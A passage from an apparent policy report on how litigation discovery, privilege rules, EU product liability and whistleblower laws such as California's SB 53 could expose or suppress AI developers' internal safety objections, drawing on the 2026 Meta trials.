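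Two California judges reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and disagreed with her. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, business groups supporting Meta, quote both rulings in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The federal judge noted that the versions from before and after the legal advice still existed, so nobody had irreversibly altered any evidence. The state judge held that lawyers may confidentially advise on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Meta has said that it didn't delete or destroy any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

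Williams refused to reconsider, and on 16 July the District's Court of Appeals declined to intervene, as MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports. The appeal judges didn't fully endorse her conclusion, because they asked only whether Meta had shown that the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" it, which is a very demanding test. Meta's August settlement with the states also covers the District, according to News From The States, so the courts' disagreement remains unresolved.

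The exception also depends on when a document was written. In the authors' suit over books that Meta used to train its AI models, a federal judge held in September 2025 that the authors had not justified applying the exception to a document written after the alleged crime had ended (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025)).

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California. Under the January rulings, a company's lawyer there could advise the biological safeguards team to drop a planned test, or to describe the next weakness it finds in milder terms, and the advice would probably stay confidential. A ban on altering records would not apply to a test that the lawyer persuaded the team not to run.

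The Chamber and NetChoice defend such advice as routine. Lawyers tell employees to mark guesses as guesses and to avoid legal conclusions such as "this is negligence", because one person's loose wording can look like the company's settled view. The concern is fair. In an internal chat that became public in the litigation, a Meta researcher likened Instagram to a drug, which was a vivid remark rather than a research finding. The two groups also cite a lawyers' guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. A safety engineer who followed such advice too eagerly would understate problems, for example by writing that a filter "may benefit from further hardening".

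### What juries saw in 2026

On 24 March, the New Mexico jury reached the first verdict and imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta. The jurors had reviewed a large amount of Meta's internal correspondence and reports on child safety, and had to decide whether particular public statements by Mark Zuckerberg and other executives misled users (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Internal research is especially powerful in a case like this because jurors can compare it directly with the company's public statements. In August the judge found that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, ordered it to adopt new safeguards, and added $567 million for a fund to repair the harm (Gil (2026), *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*).

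A day after the first verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Her lawyers used documents about Meta's business strategy, including one that read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to The Public's Radio's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million*. Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13.

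The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta's share was $2.1 million (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). One juror said they had wanted the companies "to feel it" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The trial judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

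The Tennessee trial produced the closest parallel to the invented case. A former executive who oversaw responsible innovation testified that Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns that image filters imitating cosmetic surgery could harm teenagers (Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*). She also said Meta's employees generally meant well on safety. The states' 2023 complaint had already quoted an email about the same dispute. After Zuckerberg decided in 2020 to allow the filters, an executive wrote that she would support him but wanted to say "for the record" that she thought it was the wrong decision given the risks. He had argued that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. The exchange contains nearly everything a dissent record needs, but a jury didn't hear about the dispute until six years later.

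Tennessee's case ended in a settlement, which Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center*, describes as a record for the state. On 26 August, Meta settled a federal case that four states were trying in Oakland. The trial was in its second week, and Zuckerberg had not yet testified. The deal covers 47 states. Ortutay and Chan report that it includes limits on teenagers' daily use and an independent auditor to check the new safety features.

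Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its competitors adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The guaranteed part is about $1.2 billion a year, which is only 0.6 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue but far more than any fine under SB 53.

### Whether Meta then restricted its research

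Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Haugen's leak, according to a March 2026 CNBC article quoted by the blogger Currier. Other evidence supports this. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, though it was also reorganising more widely. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on young people's use of virtual reality. According to the *Washington Post*, which obtained the employees' documents, the lawyers suggested running sensitive studies under privilege and avoiding words such as "illegal". One researcher said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager described adults making sexual approaches to his younger brother.

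Meta called these examples selective and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. Staff had proposed one audit that Meta never carried out, but a spokesperson said other research on the subject had led to new parental controls and default settings (Egypt Independent). A senior data analyst told the Tennessee jury that user research should stay internal because he had seen in the leak how easily outsiders could misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

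There is good evidence that Meta's lawyers influenced which questions researchers asked and how they described the answers. It is much less clear how far the amount of research fell, because nobody outside Meta has compared its studies before and after 2021. The leak and the lawsuits also came too close together to separate their effects. The District learned of the lawyers' advice only because researchers had described it to each other in writing.

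Litigation has also had its intended effect. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reports that after the March verdicts, companies began reassessing their products with more emphasis on children's safety, including age verification. A company can make such improvements while also becoming more careful about what it writes down.

### Suits against AI developers

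AI companies may be easier to sue than Meta was. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta relied on it for years but couldn't use it to delay discovery. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that both federal appeals courts to consider the question have refused to let companies appeal immediately when they lose a Section 230 argument early in a case. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer has a weaker claim to the law's protection. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) makes this point about AI companies in general. The $42 billion in that title includes a separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

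OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, face consumer safety and wrongful death suits (Futurism's *Bells Tolling*). The legal group Tech Justice Law has brought cases over suicides, delusions and a fatal overdose, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability*.

One of these suits contains an allegation much like the invented case. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to release it before a Google launch, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for the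 death. The parents filed this complaint before discovery, and newspapers had already reported in 2024 that the testing was rushed, so the plaintiffs didn't necessarily have a memo, even though their allegation is specific.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits, including one in Florida that had survived a motion to dismiss. They didn't disclose the terms, and other families will probably never see the companies' internal documents.

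State attorneys general can subpoena documents before they sue, but they may not get them. When California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, the state was still complaining that its subpoena had produced little, so it had few internal objections to quote.

Discovery in a business dispute has exposed one important internal objection at OpenAI. Elon Musk sued the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and in October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in the case about a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. It was more about Altman's conduct than about the dangers of a model. But the episode suggests that dissenters, like managers, may avoid leaving a permanent record, and that testimony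 under oath can partly make up for the missing documents.

### Causation, arbitration and harm that hasn't happened

The 40 victims in the invented case would have to prove that the model was a substantial factor in their injuries. The developer would reply that the criminal could have found the same information elsewhere, and that he chose to hurt people. The memo proves that the filter was weak, but the victims would need the criminal's chat logs to prove that he got through it and needed the answers. Meta used a similar defence when it said nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

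Arbitration is a bigger obstacle for customers than for bystanders. OpenAI's US consumer terms have required users to take most disputes to a private arbitrator, where discovery is narrower and hearings are closed. The 40 victims never accepted those terms, so they could still go to court, as could an attorney general suing on the state's behalf.

Private plaintiffs can do little between the release and the attack. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people can't sue for damages in federal court over a risk that hasn't materialised. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, but negligence claims still generally require an injury. An attorney general can sometimes seek an injunction earlier under consumer protection law, if somebody tells the office about the weakness.

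The threat of a lawsuit can't make a developer take the full harm of the worst catastrophes into account. If a catastrophe caused $500 billion in damage, the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts partly address this by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the larger risk. Internal safety findings would then be central evidence, because they would help a jury judge how much worse the accident could have been.

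### The EU's new product liability rules

Plaintiffs in continental Europe have traditionally had much less access to companies' internal files than American plaintiffs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) reduces the difference for people injured by defective products. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

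An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The directive's recitals say that the company may also have to create new documents by compiling evidence it already has. A claimant could therefore ask for a list of the warnings about the filter.

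If the company doesn't disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut that presumption, but not with the evidence it refused to produce. In the invented case, the company would probably be better off handing over the memo than hiding it.

The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Nobody has yet tested whether the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk count as such rules. If they do, a developer that skipped a required assessment would be at a serious disadvantage. Where technical complexity makes a claim excessively hard to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely.

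Liability under the directive is strict, so the company pays for damage from a defective product whether or not it knew about the defect. This weakens one reason for keeping findings out of writing. In an American negligence case, the memo can show that an apparent accident resulted from conscious disregard for safety. Under the directive, it mainly helps prove a weakness that an expert could also find by testing the model. The memo could still hurt the company if the company argued that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, a defence the directive normally allows.

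Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data. It doesn't provide for punitive damages. The disclosure rule covers existing evidence, so a company doesn't breach it by failing to produce a memo that nobody wrote. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, with its own disclosure rules for high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

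### American bills on liability

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. More suits would survive dismissal and reach discovery. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a separate draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

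Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would remove some of the pressure from lawsuits in exchange for more disclosure in advance. It would shield developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, as long as the developers publish certain technical information. That information describes the model and its known limits, but needn't include an objection that management rejected.

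### What the threat is worth to a safety team

In the earlier formula, litigation has a large loss, L, and a small chance of exposure, q. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that misuse of the AI model injures people who can sue. Half of such suits reach discovery, the plaintiffs find the memo in 80 per cent of those, and the company fails to keep it privileged in 75 per cent of the cases where they find it. Then q is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.03. These numbers are invented, like the others in the formula.

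| Loss if the memo comes out | Chance that staff write it | Expected cost of overruling | What management does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.8 | $12 million | Overrules |
| $12.1 billion | 0.8 | $290 million | Follows the advice |
| $12.1 billion | 0.05 | $18 million | Overrules |

The release is worth $100 million, so if staff write down four findings in five, management defers to the safety team only when the potential loss exceeds about $4.2 billion. A loss on the scale of Meta's settlement is large enough, but two adjustments reduce its effect. First, the company would pay years later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a loss six years away counts for a little over half as much, which reduces the expected loss from $290 million to about $164 million. Second, only the extra loss caused by the memo should count, since the company might be liable without it. In Los Angeles, punitive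 damages made up half the award. If the memo accounts for half the loss here, the discounted figure falls to $82 million, which is less than the release is worth, so management overrules the safety team.

Executives may also discount the threat because they can expect to have changed jobs by the time of a trial, and shareholders or insurers will pay most of the bill. A safety researcher who warns them about a trial years away is unlikely to change many minds on her own. Her argument is stronger if juries have already punished other companies for similar decisions, so the Meta verdicts could matter to AI developers even if appeal courts later reduce them.

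Litigation also has an advantage over regulation that the formula leaves out. Thousands of people can sue without waiting for an understaffed or captured regulator, and lawyers who expect a share of the damages have good reason to read a company's internal files closely.

When a settlement is secret, the next victim's lawyers have to find the same documents again. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 bars court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard. A similar rule for AI could let plaintiffs share safety findings with the regulator in confidence, so that settling a case wouldn't hide a danger from officials.

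The incentive to avoid writing things down is harder to remove. Some laws address it by keeping safety reports out of court, but this makes the reports less useful to victims. Legislators could instead extend the European rule on withheld evidence to records that a company had a legal duty to create. If a test result crossed a set threshold and the company released the model without either a dissent record or a signed statement that nobody objected, a court would presume that management knew of the danger. A missing record would then hurt the company's case about as much as a damaging one, so its lawyers would have a reason to make sure that staff wrote down their objections. The company should be able to rebut the presumption, since people lose files by accident, but it would need better evidence than its executives' recollections.

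## Anonymous and protected reports to authorities

A jury might read a safety team's memo years after the release, but the employee who wrote it could call an authority the same evening. She could also report things that no document contains, such as how the chief executive answered her in a meeting. Employees' reports therefore depend less on written records than other sources of outside leverage do, and more on the employee's courage and whether the law covers her, the subject of her report and the office she calls.

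### The parts of a reporting right

Anyone drafting a reporting right has to answer five questions.

| Question | Possible answers | Why it matters in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Some employees, all employees, or contractors too | A contractor may have run the tests that defeated the filter |
| About what? | Breaches of law only, or lawful dangers too | Overruling the memo may be lawful |
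| To whom? | Managers, officials, legislators or the press | The chief executive has already rejected the objection |
| With how much proof? | Honest belief, reasonable belief or hard evidence | The tests show a weak filter, not a future attack |
| With what protection? | Secrecy, compensation or reinstatement | The author may want to keep working in a small industry |

Anonymity keeps the company from learning who reported, while protection against retaliation gives the employee a remedy if the company punishes her for reporting. The two can conflict, because she normally has to show that the company knew or suspected she had reported in order to win a retaliation case. That is hard to show if she has been hiding it.

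An internal report can reach someone with the power to stop a release within hours, but that person may be the one who overruled the employee who made the report. Outside officials don't depend on the company, but they know less about the model and usually move more slowly.

### Who may report under SB 53

SB 53 gives its strongest reporting right to covered employees, the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the Labor Code text on FindLaw, they may report a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the breach or danger exists.

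Other employees have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. LawAI points out that these violations now include breaches of SB 53, such as a misleading statement in a transparency report.

| Person in the invented case | May report the failed filter as a danger? | May report a misleading transparency report? |
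|---|---|---|
| Head of biological safeguards testing | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer who protects the model from theft | Perhaps | Yes |
| Product manager who read the memo | Probably not | Yes |
| Contractor who ran the tests | No | No |

It is unclear whether the engineer is a "covered employee" because the Act counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. LawAI says a court could therefore read the term to include much of a company's security staff, or limit it to a few people on the safety team. LawAI also thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company could argue in court that she is really an employee.

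The product manager's right may come too late. The company doesn't publish its transparency report until the day of release, so before 15 June he has no misleading report to complain about. He could report earlier only if he had reason to believe the company had already broken the law, for example by ignoring a promise in its own framework.

### The threshold for a danger

The head of testing has to connect the failed filter to a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. She would have a good case, because the Act's definitions on FindLaw include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company could reply that account monitoring makes the risk immaterial. It could also reply that people can already find the same information elsewhere, since the Act excludes risks from such information.

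Other serious dangers fall outside the definition. LawAI gives the example of a model that could contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, none of them large enough to count. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either, whatever its scale, because the Act covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Employees can meet this threshold without proving that 51 people will die, so a privacy advocate overstated the legal test in telling the San Francisco Public Press that they would need "a crystal ball." But an engineer can't be sure how a judge will later assess her reasons, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

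Employees covered by SB 53 may report a danger before anyone has been hurt. The newspaper also reported that the Act mostly protects warnings made after harm has occurred, but this appears to confuse two definitions. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but the Act uses that term to identify which employees it covers.

### Where a covered employee may take a report

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, although it receives companies' incident reports. Under the older statute, she could still report a breach of the law to that office.

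The phrase "federal authority" is vague. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it may not include members of Congress. The Act doesn't expressly protect public disclosure either, even if the danger is imminent.

Existing law requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill. The law doesn't guarantee confidentiality after that, when investigators start questioning the company and the risk of exposure is greater. LawAI says the external channels have no confidentiality requirements, which isn't quite right for the hotline.

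### What happens if the company retaliates

If the company dismisses the head of testing, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from using their rights, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. These protections are useful to someone who can't wait years for a verdict.

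The Act is less specific about money. It lets a successful employee recover legal fees, but Luskin notes that it doesn't spell out back pay or compensation, and that it permits agreements sending disputes to private arbitration. LawAI expects employees to be able to recover damages, and Luskin says they may also have a wrongful dismissal claim under older law, but an employee might have to sue a company with revenue above $500 million to find out.

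The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, one ten-thousandth of what the release was worth in the earlier example. Nearly all the deterrent therefore has to come from the employee's lawsuit.

### What the amendments removed

The March 2025 version of the bill protected employees generally, and early drafts also covered contractors, company officers and board members. The Public Press traces the main cuts to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, which limited the new right to covered employees and removed contractors. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties.

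The final law sets a lower threshold than the March version, which required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. But it is narrower on cyberattacks, because the March version covered them generally, including those that people direct.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and about employees using the protections unfairly. He said that protecting more people would increase the number who might do this. Business groups quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) argued that existing law already protected reports of illegal conduct, and that researchers could reasonably disagree about whether something was a substantial danger.

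The standard is subjective, as the business groups say. But an unfounded report to the attorney general does limited damage, because officials can close the file and the public-records law doesn't require them to release it. The trade-secret argument also doesn't justify protecting an employee who runs a dangerous test but not a contractor who runs the same one. LawAI notes that AI companies frequently use contractors for safety testing.

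When more people are eligible to report, each can be less likely to do so and the company still faces the same risk of exposure. In the earlier example, if staff wrote down four out of five findings, the company lost money by overruling them once the chance of exposure passed one in four. Suppose each person who knows about a finding independently has the same chance of reporting it. With five people, each needs a 5.6 per cent chance of reporting for the chance of at least one report to reach one in four. With 20 people, including contractors, each needs a 1.4 per cent chance.

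Real colleagues don't decide independently. They share the same fears, and each may hope that somebody else will report. The calculation also assumes that the authority can impose the $500 million loss in the example, which California's attorney general can't do under SB 53.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, update the employee monthly and send reports to officers and directors quarterly. This schedule is too slow for a model release. If the head of testing files a report on 8 June, the company could wait until 8 July to send her the first update, more than three weeks after the model goes on sale. The board might not see her report until September. As an officer, the chief executive would normally receive it too. The Act excludes him from the quarterly reports only if she accuses him of wrongdoing, which is a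 much bigger step than saying he made a bad decision.

LawAI also points out that an employee may use the internal channel if she acts in good faith, but the Act protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with an honest but unreasonable concern could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismisses her.

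The channel is more useful for slower problems, such as a monitoring system that engineers have neglected for months. It also lets directors hear about objections that managers have kept from them.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own channel in November 2025. It accepts reports from people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can attach documents, write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. The European Commission says officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's name. By contrast, its general AI Act Complaints Tool requires people to identify themselves and give contact details.

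Officials often can't question the sender of an anonymous tip, such as an unsigned letter. The inbox lets them do so. If the sender first reports only that a filter is weak, an official can ask how the testers defeated it and who decided to go ahead.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI supports AI insiders who raise concerns and advised the Office on the channel, so it isn't a neutral reviewer. It also says it can't verify how the protections work in practice.

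The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, to say within fourteen working days whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. For a report filed on 8 June, the first two deadlines would be 17 and 26 June, both after the release, though officials could move faster.

People who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on this confidentiality until 2 August 2026, when, on the Commission's timetable, the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover their reports. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true, even if it turns out to be wrong. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The protection extends to contractors, and to colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation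 at work.

The directive also goes further than SB 53 on public disclosure. An employee may go to the press if she has reported to an authority and the authority hasn't taken appropriate action in time. She may do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.

The directive covers breaches of EU law, not every danger. In the invented case, the report should therefore say that the company failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk and cite the filter as evidence, rather than say only that executives overruled a memo.

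The company's San Francisco staff have less protection. AIWI says they may use the European tool but don't get European protection against retaliation, which depends on having an employment contract under EU law. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the permitted recipients of reports. An engineer in California who writes to Brussels would therefore depend almost entirely on staying anonymous. AIWI suggests that she might qualify for whistleblower protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the company had misled its shareholders, but she would need a lawyer to find out.

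There are no public figures on how often either channel is used. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The European Commission's description of its tool doesn't say how many reports it has received. A low figure for either channel would be hard to interpret, as the nuclear regulator found with its own dissent procedures.

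### Anonymity in a team of five

Suppose only the five members of the safety team know about the failed filter, and one of them reports it. An official then asks the company how the filter handles requests that users split into pieces. The executives now know that the report came from one of those five people.

With no other clues, each member has a 20 per cent chance of being the source. But the head of testing wrote the memo and argued for a delay, so the executives might think she is four times as likely as each colleague to be the source. That would make her probability 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50 per cent. If the official also mentions a test log that only she and two others had opened, her probability rises to 4 ÷ 6, or 67 per cent.

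An encrypted inbox can't hide her identity, because the facts in the report identify her. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly stop companies from trying to identify people who use the internal channel. The investigation could also hurt the four colleagues who didn't report. California's older whistleblower law protects an employee whose company wrongly believes that she reported a violation, but SB 53's provision on dangers has no such wording.

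When a tip concerns an internal safety memo, the AI Office can help protect the source by sending every large developer the same request for safety recommendations that management rejected. The company then has to disclose the memo but learns nothing about the tip. Officials would need to send such requests regularly, or the timing would reveal the source.

The company could also tell more people about the finding. If 200 employees had read the memo, and the executives still thought the author four times as likely as anyone else to report it, the probability they assigned to her being the reporter would fall to 4 ÷ 203, or 2 per cent. Anthropic's promise to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees has this side effect. However, circulating the method for defeating a bioweapons filter to 200 people is dangerous, so it would be safer to circulate only the recommendation and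 the result.

Managers who fear reports have an incentive to share each finding with fewer people, which reduces the number of possible reporters and makes anyone who does report easier to identify. Even when a finding is documented, limiting access to it can keep it from authorities, much as avoiding a written record would.

An anonymous reporter also needs a way to prove later that she was the source. The authority could keep a sealed receipt with the date and a code known only to her. If the company dismissed her, she could reveal the code to the court. She would still have to show that the company suspected her, but it couldn't deny that she had reported.

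### The federal proposals

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to change that. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

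That wording is well suited to a safety finding that executives have overruled. The head of testing could argue that a failed filter was a substantial and specific danger, and that releasing the model on schedule was not an appropriate response. She would need only a reasonable belief, and would not have to estimate how many people might die. Executives who had tested their account monitoring could answer that they had responded appropriately, but they would be disputing the danger, not her right to raise it.

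The bill covers contractors and former employees, and it names Congress as a permitted recipient of reports. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first. If the department didn't decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. The company couldn't use a contract to force her into arbitration.

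In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), written in August while the amendment was still pending, called this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress passes the defence bill almost every year. The original bill hasn't moved since the Senate referred it to committee on 15 May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

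A third text, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), is much harder to interpret. This discussion draft from June copies most of the Senate bill's remedies and also covers contractors, but it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. It then adds disclosures covered by the existing statute for federal employees, which protects warnings of substantial and specific dangers. A court could read this as giving AI company staff the same right or as merely repeating a rule for civil servants, an ambiguity Congress could remove with one sentence.

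| Feature | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects reports of lawful dangers | Yes, if catastrophic | Yes, if substantial and specific | Unclear |
| Covers contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protects reports to Congress | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Back pay | Not specified | Double | Double |
| Bans forced arbitration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Status | In force | In committee; defence-bill version pending in August | Discussion draft |

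The draft's ambiguity matters more because another section would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's general whistleblower law would survive, since the draft exempts laws of general application, but a company could argue that the draft blocks SB 53's special right to report catastrophic dangers. If the company won, and if the federal provision covered only reports of violations of law, the head of testing would lose her right to report a danger that broke no law. The block would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

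### What studies of fraud have found

The best research on whistleblowing concerns financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds not revealed by the company's own management, employees revealed 17 per cent, auditors about 10 per cent and the SEC about 7 per cent. Employees revealed more than auditors or the SEC because they already had the information.

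In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. The study included only frauds that became public, so it can't show how many employees stayed silent or how many companies quietly fixed a problem after an internal complaint.

Money seems to encourage reports. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often share what the government recovers from a fraudulent company, and 14 per cent elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, but *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a later study, found that stronger financial incentives under the federal False Claims Act led to more lawsuits. The government also joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements, so the extra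 cases weren't simply worthless claims.

Rewards can also discourage reporting. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) gave more than 2,000 people hypothetical cases of misconduct and varied the legal incentives to report it. For people who felt a strong moral duty to report, an offer of money could make reporting less likely. Although the cases were hypothetical, the finding may apply to AI safety staff, many of whom probably feel such a duty.

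*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed more than a million internal reports from a large operator of corporate hotlines. A company one standard deviation above the average in reporting had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent lower settlement costs over the next three years. The most likely explanation is that employees report more when they expect managers to listen, and managers who listen fix problems sooner. But well-run companies may have both more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits, and the study couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

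### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

Two of these findings probably carry over to AI companies. Safety staff know about dangerous models long before auditors or regulators do, and their managers have similar reasons to punish them for reporting. The hotline study also suggests that a board should worry if its anonymous channel receives no reports.

The evidence on detection applies less well to AI safety reports. An investigator can usually establish whether a company invented its sales figures, but the dispute over the failed filter concerns the chance of a future attack. If a weakness like this had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, 99 out of 100 justified warnings would look like false alarms by the end of the year. Colleagues might conclude that the people who reported were cranks, and officials might stop taking their calls.

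The SEC's rewards for whistleblowers would be difficult to copy. The SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. A similar share of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be at most $300,000. An employee can have more than that at stake. Sayidali and colleagues recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In Europe, the AI Office offers no rewards. If it paid 10 per cent of the $510 million fine in the earlier example, the reward would be $51 million, which could tempt an employee to let a problem grow before reporting it.

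A danger that breaks no law may also produce no fine, and therefore no reward. Protecting an employee's salary and equity is better because it keeps her from losing money for reporting, without making her richer if the company is found guilty. SB 53 bans retaliation in general terms but doesn't mention equity, which can be worth far more than a safety researcher's salary.

### The dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026

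In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. The public evidence doesn't show who is right.

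SB 53's new right probably would not have covered her objections, because harm to children from a consumer product isn't usually a catastrophic risk under the Act. The older California law might have covered them if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law and had told a manager that it would.

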